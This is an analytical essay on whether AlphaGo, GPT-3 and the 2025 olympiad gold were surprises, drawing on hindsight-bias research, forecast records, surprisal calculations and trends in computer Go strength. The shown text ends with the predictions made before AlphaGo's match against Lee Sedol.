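# What was predicted before AlphaGo, GPT-3 and the AI olympiad gold medal, and what was said afterwards

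## How to tell afterwards whether a result was a surprise

Some people describe three results in artificial intelligence as shocks to the whole field, while others say that well-informed people had seen them coming. AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat professional players at the board game Go in 2015 and 2016. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, could take on many tasks after reading a few examples. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six proof problems worth 42 points in total.

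- October 2015: AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, the European Go champion, in private. DeepMind announces it on 27 January 2016.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3.
- July 2025: OpenAI (on the 19th) and Google DeepMind (on the 21st) announce scores of 35 out of 42 at the IMO, exactly the threshold for gold.

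Google wrote on its blog that AlphaGo won the Lee Sedol match "to everyone's surprise, including ours", and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* described the program as "coming out of nowhere". Commentators disagreed about the olympiad result within days. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) said "This was not expected" and added that gold had been unlikely according to prediction markets. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the ability the systems showed was "nothing new".

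The best evidence of whether a result was a surprise is a contemporaneous record: a dated statement, forecast, price or bet from before its author knew the outcome. Anything a person says about their expectations after learning the outcome, even the same afternoon, is a retrospective claim. It can't settle the question, because knowing the outcome changes what people say they expected. The cutoff depends on when each person learned the outcome. A forecast about Go from November 2015 is a contemporaneous record if it comes from an outsider, but not if it comes from someone at DeepMind who knew about the Fan Hui match.

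### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more likely, or more foreseeable, than they did before. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes three forms. In memory distortion, people misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"). In inevitability, they come to think that events could hardly have turned out otherwise ("it had to happen"). In foreseeability, they believe that they could have predicted the outcome themselves ("I knew it would happen"). Only memory distortion can be checked directly against a person's old forecast. If someone says in 2026 that language models were bound to reach olympiad gold, a diary entry from 2021 may show that they did not think so then, but it cannot refute the claim, which is about the world rather than their past beliefs.

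Changing one's mind after a result is not in itself a bias. A researcher who came to think more highly of neural networks after AlphaGo had learned from the result. According to Roese and Vohs, the mistake is to apply the new knowledge to the past, for instance when judging what a forecaster in 2014 should have said.

The founding experiment on hindsight bias is in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and judged from it how probable each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group and therefore false for three of them. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%,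 compared with 57.2% among students who were told that the British had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and six runs of the experiment. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average, whether or not it was true.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students rated the relevance of a sentence saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, an old graph or half-forgotten paper about AI could easily look like an obvious signal once everyone knows what followed. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending and asked them to answer as if they had not known it, but they still overestimated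 what they would have known.

These students had made no forecasts of their own to misremember. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974; published in a journal in 1975) tested whether people misremember their own forecasts. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and in some groups months before, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, for example that Nixon would meet Mao at least once. Two weeks to several months later, they were unexpectedly asked to recall these probabilities, and then said which of the events they thought had happened. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students erred mostly upwards, remembering higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. For events they believed had not happened, 57% erred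 mostly downwards, which is not much better than chance.

So the past seemed less surprising to the students than it had been. They believed that one in ten of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. Of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they believed almost none had happened. Many students dropped out between the two rounds, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect.

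Hindsight bias is modest on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a similar result, a correlation of 0.17, which converts to roughly 0.35 standard deviations. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for almanac questions (such as the distance between two cities), and AI milestones are real events. Of the 95 studies in the 2004 paper, 83 had been published, and since journals prefer positive findings, the true average may be lower still.

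Replications of the 1975 study are mixed. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and failures from 2024 and 2025. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found the bias both in people's memory of their own estimates and in comparisons between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. Contrary to the popular picture, participants in *Hindsight bias redefined* (Fessel, Epstude and Roese, 2009) remembered that they had been uncertain and were wrong only about timing. The bias is probably real, but it is too small and uneven to justify dismissing a particular person's "I expected this", which may be true.

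Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't help much either. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, reports that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might. Dated records are the obvious material to use for that.

### When people exaggerate their surprise

Memory can also err in the other direction. Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, reported that people remembered expecting very surprising events less than they really had. Mark and Mellor objected in *We don't expect it happened* that the supposed reversal appeared in ratings of a product's quality, a different kind of judgment from those in which others had found hindsight bias. Ofir and Mazursky (1997) then reported three more experiments in *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight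 bias?*, in which low or moderate surprise produced the usual bias and high surprise reversed it. They proposed that people notice a strong feeling of surprise and infer that they must have been far from expecting the outcome.

That seems to conflict with evidence that surprising outcomes sometimes increase hindsight bias. Pezzo (2003), in *Surprise, Defense, or Making Sense*, proposes a way to reconcile the two and supports it with four experiments. When an outcome is unexpected, people look for an explanation. If they find a good one, the surprise fades and the outcome seems to have been likely all along. If they don't, the surprise remains and the bias shrinks or reverses. Expected outcomes produce little bias because there is little to explain.

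Applied to AI, Pezzo's model roughly predicts that observers' memories should have drifted towards "I knew it" more after AlphaGo than after the olympiad gold medal, at least at first. DeepMind published an account of how AlphaGo worked when it announced the Fan Hui match, so observers had an explanation from the first day. OpenAI said much less in July 2025 about how its model had reached gold, and one observer, thebayesian (2025), wrote in *thebayesian's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, of being "pretty puzzled" about the set-up. This prediction applies a laboratory finding far outside the laboratory, so it is more a reason to check the records in both directions than a result to rely on.

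People's motives also affect whether they call a result a surprise. Roese and Vohs note that "I never could have seen it coming" absolves the speaker of blame, and that people say it more readily about things within their control, while bystanders gain more from "I just knew it". A professional forecaster who missed a result therefore has a reason to call it unforeseeable, and a spectator has a reason to claim foresight. One person can also show both tendencies. In an experiment with 210 people, *Controllability and hindsight components* found that after bad outcomes people lowered their judgments of how foreseeable the event had been and raised their judgments of how inevitable it was. A company announcing a result also has a reason to call it surprising, because surprise makes the achievement look bigger, but these experiments don't cover that motive.

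### Surprised by what?

Much of the disagreement over whether a result was a surprise disappears when people say what surprised them. It might be the date, the method, who did it, or what the result implies about the future.

Expectations about the date are the easiest to check. On the day DeepMind announced the Fan Hui match, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) that many experts had not expected AI to crack Go within the next decade. Her remark doesn't show whether they doubted it would ever happen. A result can also be surprising for its date but not for its method. A report in the Daily Herald described AlphaGo's victory as arriving years ahead of expectations, then quoted the judgment that the program "does not advance the state of the art in machine learning".

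In 2025, how surprising a gold medal was depended a good deal on who won it and with what kind of system. DeepMind had come close the year before, scoring 28 points with a more specialised system that took longer than the contest allows. For that reason, and because the problems were unusually easy, thebayesian found gold for DeepMind "not surprising". But thebayesian was surprised by gold for an ordinary reasoning model, which is a general-purpose language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Quoting only the first half of that opinion would wrongly suggest that thebayesian had expected both. In Go, too, part of the shock was about the contender. Scientific American contrasts AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the chess computer whose team had worked towards its match for ten years and whose challenge to the world champion was widely expected.

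What a result implies is the hardest of the four to pin down. In July 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called an AI gold medal immensely impressive. Litt asked whether it put an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not". He denied only that the proof was *clearly* in sight, and added that some or all of the obstacles to AI doing research mathematics might fall soon, or might already have fallen. Quoting only "Obviously not" would make his cautious remark look like a flat prediction.

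### Which records to trust

An offhand quotation is the weakest record of what people expected. It rarely includes a probability, and a phrase like "not for a long time" can mean three years or thirty. People who quote it later have also usually picked it from many because of how things turned out. It shows that at least one person held a view, but not that the field shared it.

Surveys do better on that point, since they put the same question to many experts and can ask for numbers. But response rates are low, the answers are sensitive to wording, and respondents face no penalty for being wrong. Most surveys record opinion at only one time, which may be years before the event.

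A crowd forecast combines the probabilities given by many people on a platform such as Metaculus. It adds a history of dated updates and resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the question counts as yes or no. Participants also build up a track record. But an obscure question may attract only a few dozen people, some of whom never update their forecasts, and they may not resemble the researchers whose surprise is in dispute.

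In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Traders lose money when they are wrong, but on sites such as Manifold it is play money, which gives them less incentive to be accurate. When few people trade, one enthusiast can move the price. Contracts that pay out years from now tie up funds, which discourages people from correcting a price that is slightly off.

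The rules of a market or crowd forecast matter as much as the number. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* required the AI to work under the same time limits as human contestants, and reliable publications to report the result within a month of the contest. A trader who was sure that an AI would solve five of the six problems could still have bought "no" if they expected it to take three days, so a low price didn't necessarily mean that traders doubted AI's ability at mathematics.

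A public bet between named people is the strongest evidence of sincere belief, because each has risked money and reputation on a number. The odds give a bound on each person's estimate. Someone who risks $90 to win $10 that an event will not happen should think its probability is below 10%, and the person on the other side should think it is above 10%. But a bet doesn't show what the people who declined it believed, and bettors are not typical of their field. Some mainly want to make a point. Even a mediocre survey is therefore better evidence of a whole field's opinion than an excellent bet.

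### Measuring surprise in bits

The standard measure of how surprising an event was is its surprisal, log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability someone gave it beforehand. Surprisal is measured in bits. An event given 50% carries 1 bit, one given 25% carries 2, and one given 12.5% carries 3, the same as three heads in a row from a fair coin. An event given 90% carries only 0.15 bits, and one given 1% carries 6.6. Hindsight bias can make the surprisal seem lower than it was. In an example from Fischhoff and Beyth, someone who gave an event 30% remembers having given it 50%, which lowers the surprisal from 1.7 bits to 1.

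Surprisal figures for different time horizons are not directly comparable. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 10% chance of being reached in any given year, if it has not been reached already. That single opinion implies a 10% chance that it is reached within one year, 41% within five years and 65% within ten. If the milestone is reached before the deadline, the surprisal is 3.3 bits for the one-year forecast, 1.3 bits for the five-year forecast and 0.6 bits for the ten-year forecast. A distant deadline can also hide surprise about the date, because the ten-year figure is 0.6 bits even if the milestone is reached in the first year.

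The date of the forecast also matters. A platform might show 5% four years before an event and 50% in the final week, which gives 4.3 bits and 1 bit of surprise for the same outcome. Both numbers are correct. The larger one measures how far events departed from what people expected four years earlier, and the smaller one measures how much surprise remained in the final week.

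## Predictions about computer Go before AlphaGo, and whether it was ahead of the trend

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. Go was harder for programs than chess partly because it has more possible moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper in which DeepMind presented AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 moves per game for Go. That makes roughly 10¹²⁴ possible sequences of moves in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go.

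The other difficulty is that there is no simple way to score a Go position. A chess program can look some moves ahead, add up the pieces (one point for a pawn, nine for a queen) and choose the line that leaves it best off. In Go all stones are alike, and their value depends on whether their group will survive, which a single stone can decide. Strong players often see this at a glance but can't turn their judgment into rules for a programmer.

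From 2006, programmers got round the scoring problem with Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays the game to the end many times with random moves, scores a position by the share of those games it wins, and spends more time on moves that score well. By 2014 the best programs played like strong amateurs. In March of that year Crazy Stone, a program by the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom, beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a large head start of four stones, which were on the board before Yoda's first move. In a forum discussion from May 2014, *Man vs Machine article in wired* (2014), one Go player repeated a popular saying that a top professional would need four stones to beat a god.

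### Forecasts on record before AlphaGo

The longest forecast dates from July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, a Princeton astrophysicist and Go fan who did not work on AI, as expecting it to take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months. Looking back in a 2016 piece carried by the Deccan Herald, the reporter called Hut's view "the prevailing wisdom". Others in the 1997 article were also pessimistic, including the programmer David Fotland, who dismissed brute-force search as worthless for Go, but only Hut predicted a hundred years.

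Another forecast sounds just as gloomy, but it covers only chess-style search. Bob Myers, who ran a website about Go, estimated in the Taipei Times (2006) that this method would need about 10²⁷ times as much computing power for Go as for chess. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that increase would take about 135 years, which is why he spoke of the 22nd century. In the same article, a Microsoft team described trying a different method, in which a program learned from professionals' games.

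Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, was far more optimistic. He wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that a machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight and a half years later, but not by the method Hsu expected. He wanted to apply Deep Blue's approach to Go, using hardware that could search more than 100 trillion positions per second and better ways of discarding bad moves, and he expected Monte Carlo techniques to play no significant part. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, and against Fan Hui it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu was organising a student project to test his ideas, so he had a stake in the forecast.

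In May 2014, after Crazy Stone beat Yoda, a Wired reporter asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said. "But I do not like to make predictions." The reporter added that even ten years might be too optimistic. The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) quoted Coulom's answer that month. An undated Big Think summary of the Wired article attributed the forecast to several people ("Experts predict"), changed "maybe ten years" to computer dominance being "at least 10 years out", and omitted Coulom's caveat.

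Turning Coulom's remark into a probability takes some guesswork. If he meant a 50% chance of a win within ten years, with the same chance each year until it happened, he gave about 10% to a win within eighteen months. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui about eighteen months later, so on this reading the win had a surprisal of 3.3 bits. If he meant that ten years was the earliest plausible date, the surprisal was much higher, and if he was only being polite to a reporter, the remark doesn't imply any probability.

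Readers left forecasts under the blog post. One wrote "never". Another thought ten more years should be enough but found it hard to predict, because so little money went into research on Go programs. A third, Alex Lamb, asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from wins and losses), the two methods that AlphaGo later combined with tree search. But he said in his next comment that the approach would not match the best existing programs.

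The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year. If that rate continued, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta whose group had built a leading Go program, was more hopeful. The author note to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, from July 2014, reports that he found it plausible that a computer would "beat Go's grand masters soon". Ten years earlier he had not expected to see it in his lifetime. In the article, Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledged that progress had slowed over the previous few years.

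Nobody had surveyed the field, but in 2014 three well-informed people made predictions about different feats. Coulom gave roughly ten years for a win without a handicap, Bostrom gave roughly ten years for beating the world champion, and Schaeffer said that computers would "soon" beat grand masters. The difference matters because professionals vary widely in strength.

### The Fan Hui match and the Metaculus question

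Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, the second-lowest of nine professional grades, and had won the European championship three years in a row. He lost all five formal games to AlphaGo in London on 5–9 October 2015, but won two of five informal games, in which both sides had less time to think. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

Metaculus provides the most useful outside forecast from the months before 27 January 2016, when AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was announced. It opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) on 22 December 2015. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) that the crowd forecast was 30% before the announcement and 90% after it. The question closed on 1 March 2016 with 131 forecasters and a final forecast of 90%.

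The question's page shows the 90% forecast, but the 30% comes from an account Alexander wrote five years later. The crowd's score is roughly consistent with his figures. Metaculus gives 0 points for a constant forecast of 50%, more for better forecasts and less for worse ones, and averages over the time a question is open. About five weeks at 30% followed by five weeks at 90% would have scored roughly 3 points. The crowd scored −4.4, so its forecast was probably a little below 30% at first or took some time to rise after the news.

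Metaculus forecasters gave a win in 2016 a 30% chance, which corresponds to a surprisal of only 1.7 bits. But the question covered only one year. A 30% chance in each year without an earlier win implies a 51% chance within two years and an 83% chance within five. A forecaster who gave even odds of a win within a decade, at a constant yearly rate, would have given only 7% for 2016, or 3.9 bits. The Metaculus forecasters were therefore much more optimistic than people who thought that Go was a decade away. However, at most 131 people contributed to the forecast, and they may have known little about Go.

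In January, people learned that a program had already beaten a professional, more than two months before the question opened. The crowd never gave a probability for that win, so the forecast also does not measure that part of the surprise. According to Alexander, the forecast stopped short of 100% partly because forecasters debated whether the Fan Hui match was official enough to count. Going by the question's title, it could not count anyway, since it took place in 2015. The 90% was a forecast that AlphaGo or another program would beat some professional during 2016, when the Lee Sedol match was already scheduled.

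### What people remembered afterwards

Other well-known forecasts are known only from what people said after the announcement. David Levy, a chess master known for betting in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, recalled his Go forecast in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* in February 2016. He had told "anyone who would listen" that a program would not reach world-champion level until about 2035. He reasoned that programmers could not extract strong players' knowledge because the players can't explain why one position is better than another. He had not considered that DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis, whom he called a genius games player, would take up the problem. Levy's account is more believable than most because he was admitting a mistake, and hindsight bias would have pushed the date he remembered earlier, not later. However, no dated forecast backs it up.

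Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote in early 2016 that Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing programs, had told him at a conference the year before that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Brundage also recalled that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic well before the announcement. The public remarks could be checked against their dates, but the conversation with Bowling rests on Brundage's word, and he was arguing that the result had not been so surprising.

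At a celebration of Alan Turing's centenary in June 2012, attended by many of the world's most eminent computer scientists, a moderator asked the audience when computers would beat the best humans at Go. He started at 90 years and went down in steps of ten. Only one man stood up for less than ten years, to laughter. A writer who found the video years later described this as a failure of foresight by a whole profession.

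The video is a contemporaneous record, but the writer picked the episode because of how things turned out, and it is weaker evidence than it seems. Just before the vote, the computer-chess pioneer Ken Thompson had told the audience how over-optimistic his colleagues had once been about chess. Some people seem to have understood "50 years" as "within 50 years" and others as "in about 50 years". Many never raised a hand. The story also doesn't establish how the famous guests in particular voted. The audience was probably too pessimistic, but the vote doesn't provide a median forecast.

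Most experts who commented the day after the announcement remembered expecting computers to master Go at a later date. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, told the Future of Life Institute that researchers had thought it would happen eventually, but not "so soon". Her account fits the records from 2014 better than the idea that Go had seemed impossible for computers.

### How far ahead of the curve?

In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from computer Go's past progress and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in 2015. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 as the date when programs reached the top human level, because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May. Yamashita's prediction was therefore one or two years too early.

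But the curve flattened after 2011. Zen, one of the strongest programs, beat a leading professional with a four-stone handicap in March 2012. Crazy Stone still needed four stones in 2013 and 2014. Repeating Yamashita's exercise in 2014 would have given a later date.

Working out how much later requires a common scale for handicaps and grades. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a web page that plots public games between programs and humans, uses a scale in which one amateur dan equals one handicap stone and one professional dan equals a third of a stone. On this scale, a professional of the ninth dan, the highest grade, equals nine amateur dan. A handicap of four stones is effectively worth three and a half, so a program that needs four stones to beat such a player is at about five and a half amateur dan, three and a half below the professional.

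On this scale, Bostrom's forecast of about a decade was longer than his stated rate implied. At one dan a year, programs would gain three and a half stones in three and a half years. Counting every professional grade as a full step gives about a decade, but those grades are much closer together. Bostrom may have had other reasons for caution.

The rate of improvement is uncertain too. At the end of 1997 the leading program was at about six kyu, a beginner's grade (kyu grades count down to one before the dan grades begin). Reaching five and a half dan by March 2014 meant gaining about ten and a half stones in sixteen years, or 0.65 stones a year. The table shows when programs would have matched the best professionals under different assumptions.

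| Starting point | Stones still to go | Stones gained per year | Level with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen, March 2012 | 3.5 | 1 | September 2015 |
| Crazy Stone, March 2014 | 3.5 | 1 | September 2017 |
| Crazy Stone, March 2014 | 3.5 | 0.65 | August 2019 |
| Zen, January 2016 | 2 | 1 | January 2018 |

The last row reflects a burst of progress just before DeepMind's announcement. Programmers began using deep neural networks for Go in late 2014. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen with such networks briefly reached seven dan on KGS, a server where people and programs play Go online. Facebook's program darkforest reached a solid five dan there, two or three dan higher than a few months earlier. These gains came too late for the chart in DeepMind's paper, so by the time people read it, the chart overstated AlphaGo's lead over its rivals.

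Measured by the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo arrived between six months late and three and a half years early relative to the trend. Measured by the Ke Jie match, the range is from 20 months late to a little over two years early. The crossing would fall in 2026, a decade after the announcement, only if programs gained about 0.3 stones a year after March 2014, less than half their average since 1997.

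There was a case for such pessimism. Progress in Go had come in steps. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors barely helped because programs had no good way to use them. Progress then resumed with Monte Carlo tree search. In 2014 it looked as if programs might have stalled again, and the Wired reporter suggested that they might need another breakthrough of that size. He was right in the sense that deep neural networks were that breakthrough. The scale also assumes that a stone is equally hard to gain at every level, which may be false near the top. The dates in the table are accurate to within a couple of years at best, but that is enough to make a ten-year lead look implausible.

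### Did Google simply spend more?

In the analysis he published before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage argued that even a modest lead over the trend needed adjusting, because AlphaGo differed from earlier programs in more than its algorithm. DeepMind had used more hardware and more people than anyone before, and a large collection of human games. A fair comparison would require estimating how strong the older programs would have been with the same resources.

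His best evidence was in DeepMind's own paper. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, and the largest version DeepMind tested used 1,920 and 280. At a public event in November 2014, programs had played on laptops with two processor cores. DeepMind measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 230-point lead means winning 79% of games, about the difference of one amateur dan. AlphaGo's rating rose from roughly 2,200 on the smallest set-up, an amateur's level, to well over 3,000 on the largest, a professional's level, which is a gain of at least three and a half dan from hardware alone.

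Brundage estimated that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two working on Go at Facebook. DeepMind also trained AlphaGo on 30 million positions from games on KGS. Brundage concluded that people should be "slightly" less impressed by the suddenness of the result, though he still thought it was a real achievement and perhaps a few years ahead of schedule.

The hardware part of this argument is weaker than the processor counts suggest. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. The version that ran on many machines beat it in 77% of games, which corresponds to about 210 Elo points, or slightly less than one dan. So most of the three and a half dan came from adding processors within one machine.

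The single-machine version of AlphaGo was also far ahead of other programs, winning 494 of 495 games against them. It still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave a four-stone handicap, which implies a lead of more than four stones. At one stone a year, programs would have needed more than four years to improve that much. Crazy Stone and Zen already had plenty of ordinary processors, having entered the 2014 tournament on 64-core machines.

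These games probably exaggerate the gap. Adding the cluster's advantage to the four stones would put AlphaGo almost two stones above the best professionals, but DeepMind claimed only that it played at their level. A stone between two programs may not be worth the same as a stone between a program and a person. Still, the correction would have to be very large for the hardware used during the games to explain the lead.

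To train AlphaGo to judge positions, DeepMind had it play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. An independent programmer in 2014 could hardly have done that, whatever machine they used in tournaments. Nobody has measured how strong Crazy Stone would have become if twenty researchers had worked on it with Google's computers. Brundage himself suggested running the older programs on a comparable cluster, which would have answered at least part of the question.

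### A break from the trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, drew the opposite lesson on the day of the announcement. He wrote on Facebook that the result was "at least one decade faster than trend in computer Go". He thought this refuted the idea that progress always follows a smooth curve and that new algorithms never cause sudden jumps. The implications concerned him more than Go itself. He thought that if a fairly simple learning method could pick up a skill that humans acquire by intuition, human intelligence might be less complicated than people thought.

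Yudkowsky cited DeepMind's paper for his claim that AlphaGo was a decade ahead of the trend, but Silver and colleagues wrote only that people had believed the feat to be at least a decade away. They did not compare AlphaGo with a curve of past progress. A program can arrive earlier than experts expected and still be on trend if the experts expected slower progress than the curve suggested, as Coulom and Bostrom apparently did. Yudkowsky also wrote that he had named sharply above-trend performance at Go by a neural network as a warning sign in private conversations. That may be true, but he made the claim afterwards, and nobody outside those conversations can check it.

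His broader point holds despite the mistake, since AlphaGo was still a jump of three or four years and had a large lead over the other programs in DeepMind's tests. Brundage's method is also open to objection. Every breakthrough involves more of something, such as hardware, data, money or talent. If people can choose the adjustment after seeing the result, they can always find a curve that fits it, and no result could ever count as a break from the trend. Brundage partly conceded this when he wrote that it wasn't obvious whether AlphaGo deviated from an "appropriately-adjusted trend", since hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

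The objection applies more to some of Brundage's adjustments than to others. DeepMind measured how extra processors affected AlphaGo's strength, so there is data to support the hardware adjustment and to limit how much it can explain. The adjustment for team size had no earlier curve relating the number of researchers to playing strength in stones. Yet the idea that money mattered predated AlphaGo. In May 2014, the blog reader hesitated over his ten-year forecast because research budgets for Go were so small. Brundage also mentioned that game-AI experts at a gathering a year or so before the announcement had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress, though that is again a recollection.

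Much of the dispute is about whether to plot progress in computer Go against years or resources. AlphaGo was somewhat early for its year, but it may have been on time for the resources behind it. To predict it from resources, a forecaster in 2014 would have had to foresee that a rich company would assign a large team to a board game, which is what Levy said he had overlooked. For someone forecasting the date, it hardly matters whether the surprise came from a new algorithm or a new budget.

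Neural networks, reinforcement learning and Monte Carlo tree search all existed before AlphaGo. Dean (2026) wrote in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that AlphaGo was built from "fairly standard pieces", most of them familiar to the students in a reinforcement-learning class at Cornell. But students in 2026 know these pieces partly because AlphaGo made the combination famous. Lamb knew two of them in 2014 but expected them to fall short of the best Go programs.

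### "A decade early"

The claim that AlphaGo came ten years early goes back to DeepMind's announcement. In their paper, Silver and colleagues called the defeat of a human professional on the full-sized board "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", citing three earlier works in the main text. In the company's blog post *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that "experts predicted" it would take at least another ten years to beat one of the world's elite professionals, but they named no experts. AlphaGo had beaten a professional, Fan Hui, but had not yet played an elite one. On the scale above, a second-dan professional like Fan Hui is more than two stones weaker than a ninth-dan player.

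After the Lee Sedol match, the phrase was applied to that victory. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo page describes it as "a decade ahead of its time", without mentioning experts, which makes the ten years sound like a measurement. Another of the company's pages says it was "considered" a decade ahead of its time. For the tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo had beaten a world champion "a decade before many experts thought possible". "Many experts" is a weaker claim than "experts", but "thought possible" is stronger than Coulom's estimate that it would take "maybe ten years", since he never said that a win before 2024 was impossible.

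In November 2026, the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reported in *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* that academics had generally predicted it would take at least ten more years for a program to beat top professionals.

The evidence for this is weak. Coulom knew the subject as well as anyone and did make the remark, but he hedged it. Bostrom's estimate of a decade was conditional on a rate of progress that, by the usual conversion of grades, implied less than half that time. Levy's date of 2035 would support a claim that AlphaGo was almost two decades early, if his memory is right. The predictions that Hsu, Yamashita and Schaeffer made before the event count against the claim, as does the 30% chance that Metaculus forecasters gave to a win over a professional within a year. Alexander called AlphaGo's success one of the more unexpected events in the history of AI, but he remembered people expecting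 Go programs to need only "a few more years".

It is accurate to say that some experts thought it would take about another decade, but "experts predicted at least ten years" suggests an agreement that nobody had measured. Brundage pointed this out within weeks of the announcement. He knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts on the future of computer Go, and considered the claims that success was far off to be cherry-picked. The claim that AlphaGo was "a decade ahead of its time" is the least defensible, because it implies that without DeepMind a comparable program would not have appeared until about 2026. Zen was already within about two stones of the best professionals in January 2016, if its brief seven-dan rank is a fair measure, and its programmers had only just started to use neural networks.

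## The odds on AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, and how they were remembered

When DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result on 27 January 2016, it also announced that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in March. That gave people six weeks to put predictions on record. Earlier forecasts about Go had been vague about the opponent and the date. The new predictions concerned five games against one player, without a handicap, so they are much easier to check.

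### What players and researchers predicted

Most professionals who commented expected Lee to win. Ke Jie said so in January, adding that he used to think no program would beat humans for at least ten years. Google DeepMind (2016) reprinted his remark in a press release on 22 February, with the opinions of three Korean 9-dan players. Lee Changho thought Lee Sedol would win "this time". Kang Dongyoon expected AlphaGo to take some games and lose the match, but he disagreed with people who thought Lee wouldn't have to work for the $1 million prize. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, said that Lee would win easily if AlphaGo was still at its October level, but that he didn't know how much it had improved since.

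Lee Sedol predicted on 22 February that he would win 5–0 or 4–1 (Youkyung Lee, 2016, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*). He thought AlphaGo had played slightly below his level in October and had not had enough time to improve, though the result would be hard to guess in a year or two. An earlier version of the story made him sound more dismissive than he was, because it had him placing the program "a few levels" below himself. According to a note in the Daily Herald's copy, this was a translator's mistake.

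On 8 March, the day before the first game, Lee still expected to win the match but was less sure of a clean sweep. He told a press conference that, after hearing how the algorithm worked, he thought it might have acquired some human intuition (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*). He also said he might lose a game through a human mistake (Yoon 2016, *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m*).

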